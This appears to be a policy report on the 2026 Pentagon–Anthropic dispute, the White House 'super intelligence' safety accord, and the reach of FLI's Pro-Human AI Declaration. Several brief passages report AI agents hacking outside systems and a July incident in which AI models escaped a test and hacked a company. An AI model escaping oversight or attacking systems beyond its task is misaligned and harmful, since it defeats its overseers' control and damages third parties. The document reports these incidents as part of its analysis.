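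NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If that is true, the two sides were arguing more about who would set the limits if the Pentagon changed its mind than about any planned operation.

### The designation and OpenAI's contract

The Pentagon had threatened to drop Claude, to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force the company to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

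On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts.

When an agency cannot accept a supplier's terms, it normally ends the contract and buys elsewhere. The Pentagon instead invoked a rarely used supply chain law, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Congress wrote such laws mainly to deal with suppliers that might sabotage government systems or build hidden functions into them. Designating a supplier under the law also affects other companies, because contractors must stop using its product in their military work. Amodei said the government had never before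 designated an American company.

The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so most customers could keep using Claude. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

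Within hours of Trump's order, Altman had announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", and its limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The main such rule is a Pentagon directive calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a defense secretary can rewrite. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger wording on surveillance within days.

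### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing that the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked one designation and the government-wide ban. In August she ruled for Anthropic outright. She called the government's record "slim". She found that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

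The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, this meant that contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep using it.

At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might cut off service at any time because of its "ideological" views. Yet the administration was working out how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model against cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

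The appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The wording of the two laws probably explains part of the split. The law in the San Francisco case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". An American company that openly refuses a request is hard to describe as an adversary, but it can fit under "any person".

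On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but its attempt to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the company's business has failed in court.

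### What Tegmark concluded

The day after the designation, Tegmark told TechCrunch that the AI companies had brought this on themselves. He said they had for years resisted binding rules and asked the public to trust their voluntary promises, so the United States regulated AI less than sandwiches. No law forbade the uses the Pentagon might want, and he thought the companies would not be in this position if they had asked for such a law earlier.

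The criticism is only partly fair. Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 in 2025, although that law does not cover military use. But Tegmark was right about the consequence. Anthropic's limits on Claude lasted only as long as its contract, and the Pentagon could find another supplier within hours. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depended partly on a directive that one official can change. Amodei himself had said that the law was behind the technology.

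Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, told The New York Times that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about more than a contract and that the country was having its first conversation about who controls AI.

### Either side could cite the declaration

Several principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* seem to favor Anthropic. Meaningful Human Control requires that people be able to override AI, which nobody can do if a weapon picks its target and fires without them. The Liberty principle protects freedom of association, and people may avoid a political meeting if they know the government tracks who goes. Democratic Authority rejects a "unilateral" government decree, which reasonably describes Hegseth's announcement.

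But the same sentence rejects corporate decrees, and nobody elected Amodei. The Pentagon could reply that Hegseth answers to an elected president and had offered to obey every law Congress had passed. It could also cite the Meaningful Human Control principle, which does not specify which people should have control. An officer who cannot get Claude to carry out a lawful task also lacks control of it. The Off-Switch principle similarly gives the switch to "human operators" without specifying which ones, and the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would use it.

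Anthropic has the better case on weapons, since its ban would keep a person in the decision to kill. Neither side has a strong case on democratic authority. The democratic argument for "any lawful use" rests on legislators making the laws, so it is weak for a use they have never considered. If Congress has not addressed mass surveillance by AI, its silence is not the "democratic support" that the principle requires, and neither are a company's terms of service.

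The declaration would be clearer if it named autonomous weapons and state surveillance. It places most of its concrete duties on companies that sell AI to the public, whereas in this dispute a company was trying to restrain a government customer.

### Federal law when the declaration came out

The United States had no general AI law in March 2026. Older laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety applied to AI, and Congress had passed a few narrow measures, such as a 2025 law against publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

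Presidents had tried to fill the gap with executive orders, which their successors can cancel. In 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Pentagon later threatened to use the same law to remove safeguards.

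States were passing their own AI laws, and Trump wanted to stop many of them. His allies in Congress tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in a budget bill, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order with the same broad aim.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one worked indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also called for a bill to override state AI laws other than those on child safety. New York's governor still signed a safety law for the most advanced models later that month, and states kept passing laws on companion chatbots and against AI personhood.

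In March, about two weeks after FLI released the declaration, the White House sent Congress its proposal to preempt state AI laws. Supporters of preemption reasonably complain that a company selling one model nationwide could face 50 sets of rules. The main objection is that companies would have fewer limits than before if Congress overrode the state laws without passing strong federal rules. The declaration does not mention preemption, but its No Corporate Welfare principle opposes exempting AI companies from oversight, and opponents could cite it against such a bill.

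### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after losing in the appeals court, Amodei signed a safety agreement with the administration that had blacklisted his company. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also signed. The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI of every kind, and the accord has little to do with superintelligence as the declaration uses the word.

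The accord calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor what its most advanced models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor should assess it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports and make sure problems get fixed. Companies should also keep their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways, a response to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

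The agreement is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Vice President JD Vance favored working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The signers' allies disagreed about how much the agreement had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

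The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

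Emil Michael, a vice chair of the government's AI task force, attended the meeting that produced these dates. In September, as an under secretary at the Pentagon, he had insisted that Anthropic was still designated a risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

The accord overlaps with the declaration on outside review but gives reviewers much less power.

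| | White House accord | The declaration |
|---|---|---|
| When review happens | During training and after release | Before development, for highly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control |
| Who reviews | Company staff, an auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | An independent overseer |
| Who sets the standards | The companies, which agreed to meet regularly for this purpose | Independent bodies |
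| Power to stop a system | None for the auditor | Authority to "prohibit, and override" |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | Civil liability for inadequate safety controls, and criminal penalties in extreme cases |

Publicly traded American companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts. But since 2002 a public board has inspected and disciplined those auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no equivalent of either safeguard, so a company unhappy with a critical auditor could hire a more lenient one the next year. The Independent Oversight principle rejects "industry self-regulation", which is how Basu describes the accord.

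The No Regulatory Capture principle forbids AI companies "undue influence" over the rules that govern them. The accord does not clearly violate this, because voluntary standards are not yet rules, but it allows for the measures to become law later. If Congress adopted what the six companies had agreed among themselves, the companies would have written much of the law they have to follow. Legislators will need their technical knowledge, but they could get it by questioning the companies alongside independent experts, without letting the companies write the first draft alone.

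### Who should decide?

Companies know their own systems better than anyone else does and can act on a danger the day they discover it. Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons relied partly on this knowledge. An engineer who thinks a product will fail and kill people should not have to supply it for that use. But a company can refuse only on its own behalf, and competitors gain from accepting what it refuses.

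The executive branch has classified information and has to act quickly in a war. Commanders can't negotiate each operation with a supplier, and Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. These are the best reasons for letting the Pentagon choose suppliers that accept its terms. They don't justify punishing a supplier that declines. An administration that sets the limits on its own surveillance also has a conflict of interest.

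States can act when the federal government does not, and other states can learn from the first one's mistakes. California and New York had safety laws for advanced models before there was a general federal one. But states could have done little in the Anthropic dispute, because federal law is supreme and a state cannot tell the Pentagon how to fight or gather intelligence.

An independent body could have expertise while keeping its distance from both the companies and the president. This option is closest to what the declaration describes. But independence is hard to protect. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism surveillance, and in January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. A new AI regulator would need stronger protection than that board had, as well as access to classified programs.

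Congress has the strongest claim to set the basic limits. The Constitution gives it power to make rules for the armed forces and control their funding, and a statute would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon. A statute would also outlast a contract, and a new president could not repeal it alone. In March 2026 the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to limit the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

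The broader proposals in Congress differ on who should decide. The House draft from June and the Senate bill under negotiation in September would both take power from the states, while Sanders and Casar want a new regulator.

The best argument against relying on Congress is that it had still not passed a general AI law by early December. Once Democrats control both chambers in January, they could pass limits on the Pentagon that Trump opposes, but would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

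## Has the declaration changed anything? Signatures, campaigns and laws from March to December 2026

No law enacted between March and early December 2026 seems to cite the declaration. Its visible effects were on campaigning. The campaign group Ekō built a petition around the declaration's text, FLI held a conference in Washington under the same "pro-human" label, and two signers helped found an alliance of more than 50 organizations.

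### Who signed, and when

More than 40 organizations and more than 100 individuals backed the declaration on launch day, according to NBC News's *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. The list grew quickly for a few weeks, then almost stopped growing. In April the Future of Life Institute listed 310 organizations and about 900 individuals. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* listed 313 organizations and 908 individuals in July, and the same totals in December.

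People may have lost interest, or the Future of Life Institute (FLI) may have stopped promoting the form. The website still invites visitors to endorse the declaration, but it also directs them to a mailing list, and Ekō collects names separately. Even so, the declaration has few signatures by FLI's standards. FLI's page of open letters lists about 150 times as many for the 2025 statement on superintelligence, though that statement is a single sentence, which is easier to agree with than 33 principles.

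The total for organizations is also inflated. Fourteen names appear twice in the April list, so its 310 entries represent 296 names. Some entries aren't organizations, including one for "Self" and two for "Humanity". Many others seem to be very small businesses, such as photographers, a travel agent and a professional organizer.

Some employees may have entered their employer's name without authority to sign for it. The Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil appears twice under its initials, and at least a dozen of its students and staff signed as individuals. Two of them probably filled in the wrong box, since a university is unlikely to endorse the text twice.

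The large signatories matter far more than the total. The teachers' union AFT has about 1.8 million members and SAG-AFTRA about 160,000, but each counts once, as does the travel agent. Judging by their place on the list, a few substantial groups seem to have joined after the launch, including Protect Democracy, which works against authoritarianism in the United States, and SAVE, a suicide-prevention charity. But most of the best-known organizations signed at the launch, so the increase from about 40 signatories to 313 added much less weight than one would expect from the numbers alone.

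The list of individuals has similar flaws, and one professor appears on it four times. It mixes public figures with people who evidently came across the form by chance, including a bus driver and a seventh-grader.

No signatory is known to have withdrawn. All the organizations on the April list were still on it in December, including Humans First, which had by then redefined itself as a conservative group. This is weak evidence of continued enthusiasm, since staying on a list takes no effort, but a public quarrel within the coalition would probably have led some signatories to withdraw.

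### Why Mustafa Suleyman's signature is hard to interpret

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, was one of the few people to sign after April. He was not on the list that month, and the total did not change after July, so he probably signed between April and July. He does not seem to have explained why he signed.

Suleyman's earlier statements fit parts of the declaration well. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes his definition of the "humanist superintelligence" his team is pursuing, which is very advanced AI that will "always work for, in service of, people and humanity". He said he rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". Until late 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred the company from doing its own research on human-level AI and limited the size of the models it could train. According to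 *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Suleyman was also willing to give up some capability to keep people in control, and he called accelerating at all costs a "crazy suicide mission".

But he told Goldman and Kahn that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was "totally right" about accelerating, and that developers should go as fast as they could without causing harm.

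The conflict with the declaration is mainly over the burden of proof. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) reports Suleyman's promise to stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us". That promise lets Microsoft continue until it sees what it considers a danger, while the declaration would require it to first get the agreement of scientists and the public, which it doesn't have.

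His proposals since then have relied on cooperation between companies. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he said it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, including by telling third parties how capable their models are. This resembles what FLI hoped for at Asilomar in 2017, before it lost faith in the companies. Telling outsiders what a model can do would help with the declaration's demands for honesty and oversight, but it would not give them the power to stop anything.

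He has also qualified his views on AI rights. In September he said, "AIs are not conscious," and warned that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). Less than two months later, he said he would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*).

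The No AI Personhood principle makes no exception for evidence that an AI is conscious. But rights don't require personhood. Laws against cruelty protect animals without making them legal persons, and Suleyman could favor something similar for a conscious machine. He could also reply, in line with the second half of the principle, that developers should never build such a machine.

FLI had kept the big AI companies out of the New Orleans meeting so that they could not dominate the drafting. Accepting Suleyman's signature doesn't undo that, because the text was already final. Displaying his name among four at the top of the page is harder to justify. It shows visitors that even an industry leader agrees, but some may also conclude that Microsoft already meets the principles, which nobody has checked.

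### Advertisements, petitions and a new alliance

The most expensive campaign by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is Protect What's Human, a series of advertisements about AI. Its budget of up to $8 million is more than FLI spent on all media and outreach in 2025. In March, FLI was running the advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which all had Senate elections in November. FLI can choose where to raise the issue, though it cannot tell people whom to vote for.

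The sum is modest by the standards of American politics. If FLI spent all of it, it would spend about 26 cents on each of the roughly 30 million people in the five states. In 2020, candidates and outside groups spent about $300 million on North Carolina's Senate race alone. The advertisements began before FLI released the declaration, so the declaration did not cause them, although the mailing list on its page belongs to the same campaign.

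Ekō's petition depends much more directly on the declaration's text. Ekō says on its main petition page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* that FLI's coalition asked for help to create the "largest public campaign on AI in history". Ekō wants a million names, which the coalition would deliver to policymakers and company executives around the world. The petition is meant to give lawmakers who already want to regulate AI a popular mandate.

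In September, Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) was still asking for help to reach a million, but Ekō does not display a running total, so it is unclear how close it has come. Ekō also set up a second website, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), with almost the same appeal. That site cites a July news story about nurses in New York whom AI had replaced and links to *A Pro-Human Path for AI*, another of FLI's websites. The campaign was therefore still active after the declaration's own list had stopped growing. This does not show how much support it had, and Ekō would have an obvious reason to publish the total if it were impressive.

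In September the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting of leaders and campaigners in Washington. The speeches by Sanders and Bannon attracted national coverage and brought FLI's arguments to people who had probably never heard of the declaration.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organizations on four continents, may be a more lasting result. Its chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute. The coalition's other co-founders include Anthony Aguirre and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty. The coalition coordinates policy work, develops messages "proven to move people from concern to action", and tries to create demand for better AI products. It also wants to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair".

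The declaration's principle on monopolies lacks a mechanism, which open systems could provide. The alliance also plans to work with governments outside the United States and China. Both projects are still plans. Since Project Liberty was promoting open technology well before 2026, the alliance might have formed without the declaration.

The Future of Life Institute has also pursued issues outside the declaration's 33 principles. It said in a November newsletter that it had filed a brief in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI.

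### Florida

The Future of Life Institute's access to a governor is most visible in Florida. Its homepage has a photograph of Max Tegmark at a discussion of AI policy hosted by Governor Ron DeSantis. DeSantis, a prominent Republican, was willing to hear Tegmark while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

It is not evidence of a formal agreement. If Florida and FLI have signed one, its text does not seem to be public. In December 2025, three months before the declaration came out, DeSantis had also proposed an AI bill of rights that included protections for children who use companion chatbots. Most likely, FLI found a governor who already agreed with it on several points, and the declaration did not change his mind.

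### Looking for the declaration in the law

A law can share the declaration's aims without having been influenced by it. Good evidence of influence would be a bill that cites the declaration, a sponsor who credits it, or wording that is unlikely to have come from anywhere else. "Race to replace" or a requirement for "pre-development review" would be more convincing than "meaningful human control", which would not be enough because campaigners against autonomous weapons had already used that phrase for more than a decade.

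No bill, congressional hearing or major party platform seems to have met that test by early December. The table lists the measures closest to the declaration.

| Measure | What it shares with the declaration | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | No Liability Shield | None, since it took effect two months before the declaration came out |
| State laws against AI personhood | No AI Personhood | Weak: three states acted by 2024, and Tennessee's sponsors gave their own reasons |
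| California's SB 947 and SB 951 | Concern about AI at work | Weak: unions backed both, and Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 |
| Casar and Waters's resolution | No Corporate Welfare | Possible: it came later and makes a similar demand, but no link is known |
| Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence | No Superintelligence Race | Plausible: Sanders spoke at FLI's assembly, but FLI first made the demand in 2025 |
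| FLI's model liability bill | Developer Liability | Direct, because FLI published both, but it is a proposal and not a law |

Timing explains some of this. Many state legislatures stop accepting new bills early in the year. California's deadline is in February, so the bills Newsom signed in September had already been introduced when FLI released the declaration. Lawmakers could have borrowed from it in amendments, but the 2027 sessions will be the first in which they can draw on it to write whole bills.

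Congress had more time, but few of its members have any formal tie to the declaration. No sitting member of Congress or governor was on the April list of roughly 900 people, not even Sanders, who later spoke at FLI's assembly and wants to ban superintelligence. The elected officials who did sign were mostly minor or retired, such as a city councilman in Burbank, California, and Jeff Denham, a Republican who left the House in 2019.

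Members often avoid joint statements, particularly ones with 33 demands that an opponent could quote against them, so their absence doesn't prove that they ignored the declaration. Staff may have read it, and a Republican may have found it easier to support child-safety rules after seeing Bannon's name next to Weingarten's. Influence of this kind is rarely recorded.

Other events in 2026 provide simpler explanations for what politicians did. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made autonomous weapons and surveillance urgent issues, and AI agents' attacks on outside systems led to new bills on hacking and to part of the White House accord.

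FLI's model liability bill is the best example of how the declaration might eventually influence legislation. A sponsor could introduce the bill without mentioning the declaration, but if a legislature passed it, the influence would be easy to demonstrate because the detailed wording on contracts and small businesses could be traced to FLI alone.

### The midterm elections

Two days after the November elections, FLI claimed success in a statement on the Senate results titled "The pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, 2026). Michael Kleinman, who runs FLI's policy work in the United States, had signed the declaration.

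Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and many of them want stricter AI rules than Trump does. Their victory makes AI legislation more likely, but it is weak evidence that voters chose candidates because of AI. Democrats had good prospects anyway, because the president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except 1998 and 2002. Also, neither party had an advantage on AI in the spring.

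To show that its advertisements mattered, FLI would have to compare voters who saw them with similar voters who did not. It could choose at random which areas received the ads, as some campaigns do. No such study seems to be public. Comparing the five states with the rest of the country would not be enough, because their Senate races differed in many other ways.

There is little sign that leading candidates campaigned on the declaration itself. A candidate for Florida's House of Representatives signed it and gave his campaign as his affiliation. The Arizona Green Party was the only political party among the listed signatories. The national Republican and Democratic parties normally write platforms only in presidential election years, so their next real chance to adopt any of the declaration's principles is in 2028.

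Political groups used the pro-human label for different political aims. FLI applied it to a movement that includes Sanders and Weingarten. Humans First, whose name expresses much the same idea, spent the months before the election promoting an "America First" policy for conservatives. A voter who heard a candidate called pro-human would have learned that the candidate worried about AI, but not whether the candidate wanted stronger unions, a treaty with China or a ban on Chinese access to chips.

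The label also had to compete with much better-funded campaigns. Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action had together announced about 25 times the maximum budget of FLI's Protect What's Human campaign, and unlike FLI, they could openly support or oppose candidates. Public First Action, which is on the opposite side from those two groups and partly funded by Anthropic, could do so too. Any study of how AI affected the election would have to separate the influence of these three groups from that of FLI, unions and local campaigns against data centers.

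### Team Human and the statement on Anthropic

In the autumn, a group of YouTube creators began a campaign with nearly the same language as the declaration but a very different structure. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks the public to sign a two-sentence statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The form asks for a postal code so that each signature can go to the signer's own representative.

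The creators include Mark Rober, who has 83 million subscribers, and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt, which has 26 million. All the creators together have more than 300 million, but that total counts people who follow several of the channels more than once, and it doesn't measure signatures. Still, Team Human can reach young people who wouldn't read a list of principles endorsed by unions and churches.

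Team Human's plan is narrower than the declaration but more specific. Governments would track advanced chips as they track nuclear materials, the United States and China would agree to slow down together, and an international body would check that they did. Unlike the declaration, the plan includes no rules on liability, chatbots or monopolies, although Team Human mentions children, artists and deepfakes as reasons for concern.

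Team Human also provides an indirect test of the declaration's influence. To make its case, the campaign links to the 2025 statement on superintelligence, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, the letter from AI companies' employees and a statement by the campaign group ControlAI. It does not link to the declaration there, although the declaration's first theme, "Keeping Humans in Charge", closely matches its own aim. Team Human evidently found the shorter, single-issue statements more useful.

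The creators' reasons for signing suggest why a single demand works. The creator behind Joseph's Machines signed because of the July incident in which AI models escaped a test and hacked a company. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos was worried about misinformation. They could ask for a slowdown without agreeing on any of this. The New Orleans participants instead put most of their different concerns into the text.

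In November, the Center for AI Safety organized another statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The Next Web reported that the signers included Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, more than the declaration attracted in nine months.

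The group behind this statement differed from the New Orleans coalition, although Tegmark belongs to both. The statement was about whether one company had kept its promises, and it appealed to people who follow the AI industry closely. Parts of the original coalition would have found it awkward to sign. The AFT, for example, relies on Anthropic, among other companies, to fund its teacher-training academy. The declaration had avoided this problem by not naming any company.

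The original signers have mostly worked separately on their own demands since March, and no bill has yet won support from the full range of them.
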